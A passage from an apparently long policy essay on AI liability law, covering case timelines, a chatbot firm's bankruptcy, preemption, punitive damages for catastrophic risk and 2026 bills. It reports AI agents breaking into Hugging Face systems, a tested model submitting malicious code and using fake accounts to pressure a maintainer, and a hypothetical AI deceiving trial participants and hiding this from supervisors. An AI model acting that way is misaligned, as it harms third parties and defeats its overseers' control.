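| *Benavides v. Tesla* | 2021 | Jury found for the plaintiffs, August 2025 | About 4 years | Tesla had said it would appeal |
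| *Walters v. OpenAI* | June 2023 | Judge ruled for OpenAI, May 2025 | 23 months | Defence win |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024 | Judge refused to dismiss most claims, May 2025 | 7 months | Settled |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | August 2025 | Judge coordinated it with similar suits, February 2026 | 5 months | Pending |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI | June 2026 | Federal judge returned it to state court, September 2026 | 3 months | In state court |

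AI companies replace their models faster than most of these cases move. The coordinated California suits concern GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. OpenAI released that model in May 2024 and its successor, GPT-5, in August 2025, a few weeks before the Raines sued. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when the lawsuits were still waiting for a trial judge. By November it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra. A verdict on which tests GPT-4o needed may not help engineers much if they are working on a very different system.

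Other legal questions, such as whether a chatbot is a product or whether its output counts as protected speech, matter as much for GPT-6.2 as for GPT-4o. The *Garcia* judge gave provisional answers in seven months, about half the time between GPT-4o and GPT-5. A binding answer from an appeals court would take much longer, and settlements can postpone it indefinitely.

Delay may also affect who wins. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, gives the example of the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in 2023. By May 2026 the case had more than 1,300 docket entries and no resolution in sight. Meanwhile, companies had invested so much in models trained on copyrighted text that a judge would now find it very hard to rule such training illegal. He recommends clearer rules from agencies and legislatures, and faster court procedures.

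His argument applies less to an award of damages to one family, which would not threaten the industry. But a ruling that every chatbot is a product might affect most developers, and judges could become more reluctant to make it as more businesses depend on the technology. Wilf-Townsend also points out that courts can move quickly when they choose to. For example, a federal judge promptly blocked the Defense Department from labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk.

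Thierer's own institute, R Street, has published a broader attack on relying on courts, *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*. Kevin Frazier co-wrote the article, which appeared on 13 November 2025, according to the University of Texas School of Law's *Kevin Frazier in the Media*. The article argues that litigation gives developers delayed and selective signals. Arbitration clauses keep many consumer disputes out of court, and people with small or intangible losses often cannot sue at all. The remaining cases are a poor sample of the harm AI does, and confidential settlements hide much of what the parties learn.

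The chatbot suits support the point about selection, since they are largely about deaths and many involve teenagers whose families could read the conversations afterwards. The article is less reliable on cost. It estimates that 70 to 80 cents of every dollar of tort spending goes to lawyers and overhead, but even the US Chamber of Commerce put the figure at 47 cents in 2022.

Frazier prefers transparency rules, supervised trials of new products and industry standards that courts would enforce rather than invent. The article would keep liability for tangible injuries caused by defective systems, and would continue to apply existing consumer protection, civil rights and contract law. This argument is compatible with Thierer's premise that current law covers most AI harms, but it makes it much harder to present lawsuits as the main way to work out how developers should behave.

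Fathom, a non-profit that Ball advises, warns that lay jurors might have to decide whether a developer chose reasonable tests ten years earlier, when the field was new and disorganised. By then, Fathom argues, companies would learn little from the answer about what to do next. Jurors in medical cases already judge old decisions with help from experts, and are supposed to apply the standards of the time. But AI has few established customs for expert witnesses to describe. Ten years is a pessimistic estimate, since the *Garcia* trial was due to begin about two years after the complaint.

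Defenders of liability can reply that companies often change their conduct long before a verdict. Snap removed the speed filter about six weeks after the appeals court revived *Lemmon*. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, while *Garcia* was still pending. The timing suggests that the threat of liability prompted these changes, but its effect is hard to separate from that of government pressure. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating companion chatbots that autumn, and senators had proposed banning them for minors.

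When companies react faster to the risk of liability, the results are not always better. Wilf-Townsend expects uncertainty about liability to make some companies avoid using AI in health care altogether, which could leave patients worse off.

### What a bankrupt developer can pay

Winning or settling a case does not guarantee that the victim gets paid. Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism. In early December it said a buyer had won its platform with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

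Bankruptcy automatically pauses most lawsuits against a company. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are usually paid first, and people with injury claims share what remains with other unsecured creditors. In a hypothetical case, a bankrupt chatbot company sells its assets for $32 million, and $12 million goes to lenders and professional fees. If 40 families have claims of $2 million each and nobody else shares the remaining $20 million, each family receives $500,000, a quarter of its loss. Compensation can therefore fall short even when the injuries are ordinary by the standards of tort law and far smaller than the catastrophes usually cited as its limit.

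Insurance or another defendant may cover the shortfall. Google could afford to pay in *Garcia*, but many start-ups have no comparable partner. The sale also weakens deterrence, because a buyer in a bankruptcy sale can often acquire a business free of earlier claims. Character.AI says its service will keep running, so the chatbot could continue under a new owner that isn't liable for its past harms.

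### What legislatures could take away

Tort law is mostly state law, and Congress could displace it most simply by extending Section 230 to text that AI systems write. Thierer reportedly called for this in 2024. Frazier's article does not propose it, but credits Section 230 with much of the growth of the American internet and warns against broad liability for controversial AI output. An extension would remove many of the court remedies that Thierer listed in 2023 as reasons not to create new rules. It would also prevent the patient with methotrexate poisoning from suing the party that wrote her instruction.

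Congress can also bar lawsuits as part of a licensing system. After *Wyeth*, patients can still sue over the labels of approved drugs, but for medical devices Congress passed a statute that displaces conflicting state requirements. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this statute barred a patient's suit over a burst catheter because the FDA had approved the device through its most rigorous process. An AI licensing law could add to tort liability or replace much of it, depending on whether Congress included a similar clause. Ball's proposal to exchange regulation for a safe harbour would be closer to the rule for devices.

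His interest in preemption has mostly concerned other kinds of state law. He told 80,000 Hours that he was much more concerned about state laws protecting occupations from AI than about frontier safety bills such as SB 53. A draft preemption statute he published later in 2025 would block particular kinds of state rules, including those on algorithmic pricing and discrimination, but leave general negligence law in place.

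On 20 March 2026 the White House released its own four-page proposal, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. Tree of Woe's *Understanding America’s AI Action Plan, Part II* (2026) describes it as a request that Congress make the administration's AI policy permanent. The framework would let states enforce general laws against AI developers, including laws that protect children and consumers, but would stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models.

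Those two provisions could conflict in the Florida State University suits. Negligence is a general law, but the plaintiffs want damages from OpenAI for harm that a gunman caused. Unless Congress said whether damages count as a penalty, judges would have to decide, probably after several more years of litigation. The Raines' claim would be safer under either reading, because it does not depend on someone else's crime.

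## Catastrophic harm and the limits of compensation

In the late-2025 debate that Shapira hosted, Ball said a company should be free to release new technology unless it acts recklessly or with gross negligence, in which case the people it hurts can sue. Tegmark asked whom the company would pay if everyone were extinct.

Ball conceded that liability does not help in that case. He added that it works poorly for most tail risks (unlikely events with extreme consequences) because the damage can exceed the wealth of even the largest companies. If OpenAI recklessly enabled a pandemic that cost $100 trillion, a lawsuit would bankrupt the company and leave most of the loss uncompensated. He called tail risks a classic case for public policy beyond lawsuits.

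But he denied that this justifies licensing models. He considers cyberattacks and engineered pathogens the foreseeable extreme dangers. He would guard against pathogens by screening orders for synthetic DNA, a policy he worked on in the White House, because someone who designs a virus with an AI model must still obtain its DNA. He also pointed to the existing controls on high-security laboratories.

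Screening works whichever model the attacker used, including one downloaded from abroad that no American licence would cover. It does little against a cyberattack, which needs no laboratory, or against an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Ball thought nobody had persuasively explained how such an escape would lead to extinction. He also doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide would not have sold it either if they had known what it did.

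Competition strengthens Tegmark's reply. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the companies most eager to release a model may be those that most underestimate its danger, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company that doesn't expect an accident.

Ball fears a different catastrophe more, a tyranny in which a small group controls the most powerful AI and most people have little say over their lives. He thinks licensing would reduce one extreme risk, which he considers very small, but make this tyranny substantially more likely.

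### What a firm stands to lose

Tegmark said that he could not start plutonium research at MIT no matter how careful he promised to be, partly because he could never pay for an accident. This is the judgment-proof problem from Shavell's framework, and the families with claims against the bankrupt Character.AI face it on a small scale. Even the richest companies may be unable to pay for the harm from a catastrophe.

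Suppose, for illustration, that a firm worth $1 trillion plans to release a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion. The firm cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is only $1 billion. A precaution that costs $20 billion would halve the risk. It would reduce expected harm by $50 billion but reduce the firm's expected liability by only $0.5 billion, so a firm that considers only its own finances will decline it.

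Strict liability does not change this result, because the shortfall comes from the firm's limited assets and not from the difficulty of proving carelessness. Actual liability might be lower still, as van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider it unfair or socially undesirable. If the catastrophe would destroy the firm anyway, the prospect of a lawsuit gives it no additional reason to take care.

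### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes making the firm pay for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug then injures 100 participants, causing each a $100,000 loss. The court finds that deploying such a system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

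This award covers the whole risk only if such an accident was certain to happen. If the chance was 1 in 5, the developer would have expected to pay only $400 million in punitive damages, and a court would have to multiply the award by five to make up the difference.

The trillion-dollar firm expects to pay $1 billion for $100 billion of expected harm, a shortfall of $99 billion. If its model also has a 1 in 5 chance of causing a smaller accident that the firm can afford, a punitive award of $495 billion for that accident would make up the shortfall. The table shows how this award would affect the firm's choices, leaving out ordinary compensation for the smaller accident. The last row adds a $5 billion fix that prevents most of the smaller accidents but doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe.

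| What the firm does | Expected harm from the catastrophe | Expected payment without punitive damages | Expected payment with the $495 billion award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 billion | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Spends $20 billion to halve both risks | $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $50 billion |
| Spends $5 billion to cut the smaller risk to 1 in 50 | $100 billion | $1 billion | $10.9 billion |

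The award makes the $20 billion precaution worthwhile, because the precaution now saves the firm $50 billion. But the firm would do better still with the cheap fix, which would bring its total cost to $15.9 billion, compared with $70 billion for the real precaution. The public would remain just as exposed to the catastrophe.

A court that understood this could raise the award to offset the lower chance of an accident, but it would then have to order the firm to pay $4.95 trillion, almost five times what the firm is worth. In this example, the method fails whenever the chance of the smaller accident is below about 1 in 10. Courts could instead reserve the largest awards for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk, but they would need to know which accidents those are.

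There may also be no smaller accident before a catastrophe, since a system could hide its aims until it can do great damage, leaving courts nothing to punish beforehand. Weil accepts that his method works badly if developers do not expect such warning shots, and that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents might not reduce the large risk. He sees no strong reason to think either situation likely, but that is a lot to assume about systems that he says nobody knows how to make safe.

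Courts would also have to estimate the probabilities. If jurors put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the award falls from $495 billion to $49.5 billion. Weil replies that a regulator needs the same estimate to decide how strict to be, and has to make it before anyone has seen the system fail. He is right that regulation does not avoid the problem, but unlike a jury, which rules once on a single accident, a regulator can revise its estimate each year.

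Existing law would block most such awards. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which Weil expects plaintiffs could seldom prove in AI cases. State courts or legislatures could relax that requirement, but they could not remove the constitutional limit on the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the smaller accident did $1 billion of harm, Weil's method would require punitive damages of 495 times the compensation. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) gives Weil's method more support. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm, but that defendant had acted in bad faith.

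In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubts that punitive damages would make developers act more safely, even if courts allowed them. The awards would vary so much that a developer might prefer to spend its money on good lawyers. He proposes that the government charge a fee before each large training run, based on a survey in which experts, including the developers, estimate the risk. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that turn out to be more common than other participants predicted. The fees could help pay for safety research.

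In the example, an accurate fee would be about $100 billion, and the firm could halve it by taking the $20 billion precaution. The fee works without any accident or lawsuit, but only if the experts' estimates are roughly right. A developer that could not afford the fee could not train the model, just as if it had been refused a licence.

### Near misses

Weil's method also depends on someone having a claim. A near miss usually gives no one a claim, because negligence requires actual harm. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, but the institute says no harm resulted.

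The same month, OpenAI agents gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), an advocacy group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. An outside group may struggle to show that the break-in injured it, but a regulator could demand a report and order changes without waiting for a victim.

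### Gap-filler or centrepiece

Because of these difficulties, legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on tort law. Van der Merwe and colleagues want it to fill the gap until regulation arrives and to support regulation afterwards. They add that even a perfect system of lawsuits would miss some harms. Election interference, for example, may damage a whole society without giving any individual an injury to sue over.

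Weil would rely mainly on liability and use regulation to cover what liability misses. His main reason is that developers do not bear the risks they create for other people, and liability corrects this directly by making them pay. He also argues that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems safe, and that a regulator can require only precautions that already exist, whereas a developer that must pay for every harm has a reason to invent better ones. Only strict liability provides that incentive, because negligence law requires no more than reasonable care.

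Unlike the common law approach that Ball described in the debate, Weil's version would have legislatures establish strict liability and punitive damages in advance, because judges may take too long to develop the rules through cases. Legislatures would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. A developer that could not persuade an insurer to cover it, or raise enough money to cover itself, could not deploy its model. Weil calls this "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and advance regulation, and it resembles a licence granted by an insurance company.

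The insurer would also need to be able to pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers usually cap their coverage, and may find risks this large and uncertain impossible to price. Compulsory insurance could therefore make developers more careful about billion-dollar accidents while leaving much of the $100 trillion risk unpriced.

Ramakrishnan, one of van der Merwe's co-authors, has since defended negligence against stricter rules. Strict liability charges a developer for the harm its model does to outsiders but gives it no credit for benefits to outsiders, such as medical discoveries. A negligence court can weigh both when it decides what care was reasonable. Weil would subsidize such benefits and still make developers pay for the harm.

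Ramakrishnan would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model behaves much as a human criminal would, for instance by breaking into a bank account, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. But he does not think any improvement in liability law would be enough, partly because he worries that liability discourages developers from investigating dangers. He thinks officials or neutral experts urgently need the power to check, before harm occurs, that developers investigate and reduce the risks.

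Tegmark goes further and wants AI systems approved before release. He compares AI with nuclear reactors. As he describes the rule for reactors, before a company may start building, it must show by calculation that it expects less than one meltdown in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate that figure from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but developers have no comparable rates for a new general-purpose model. Until someone finds a way to measure them, a strict version of Tegmark's rule would amount to a ban on the most capable systems. He would accept a ban on superintelligence, but not on the controllable tools he wants companies to keep building.

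### Proposals in 2026

Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, has since turned to liability as well. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) outlines a model bill, published in July, that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to their customers. Those that publish a model's weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving modified versions. This is close to the liability for other people's misuse that Ball opposes.

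The bill would matter most for disasters that cost more than $1 billion but less than the developer can pay. In that range, victims would no longer have to prove carelessness. For a $100 trillion catastrophe, the trillion-dollar firm's expected liability would still be $1 billion. Weil's method relies on accidents below the threshold, which would remain under existing law.

The Hugging Face break-in and other hacks led to a Senate hearing on "rogue" AI agents on 30 September. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired it, argued that companies that build AI agents recklessly should pay for the damage. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), most other Republicans on the panel were more concerned about competition with China. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, praised the common law for adapting old principles to new situations, much as Thierer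 does, but also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. He warned that hacking laws often require proving intent, which is hard when no human planned the attack.

Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking by those agents, according to Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. It would cover developers that lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack, according to 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The criminal penalties would address part of the judgment-proof problem, because an executive can go to prison even if the company cannot pay damages. They would not help with a pandemic, because the bill is about hacking.

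Hawley is also behind a bill that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for the risk of "adverse AI incidents". Roll Call reports that these include loss of control, but also a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets". Ball had predicted in the debate that a safety mandate would expand to cover jobs, and this definition supports that prediction.

*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Another House proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, followed the Hugging Face break-in and would allow emergency shutdown orders. Developers that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. This would give the government something like the recall power it lacks over general-purpose models. But a year of penalties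 at the maximum rate would total $7.3 billion, less than 1% of the value of a trillion-dollar firm, so a very rich developer might need a stronger reason to obey.

A confidential bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would give courts a role before any harm occurs. According to The Next Web, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer with inconclusive evidence could therefore go ahead, whereas licensing would make it wait. That would protect developers from the interest groups Ball worries about, but officials might not be able to prove that a danger was imminent until very late. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

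In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined stricter legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Amodei also wants evaluators to work inside the companies. This could make the court test in the leaked bill more practical, because the government could hardly prove that a model it had never examined posed an imminent risk.
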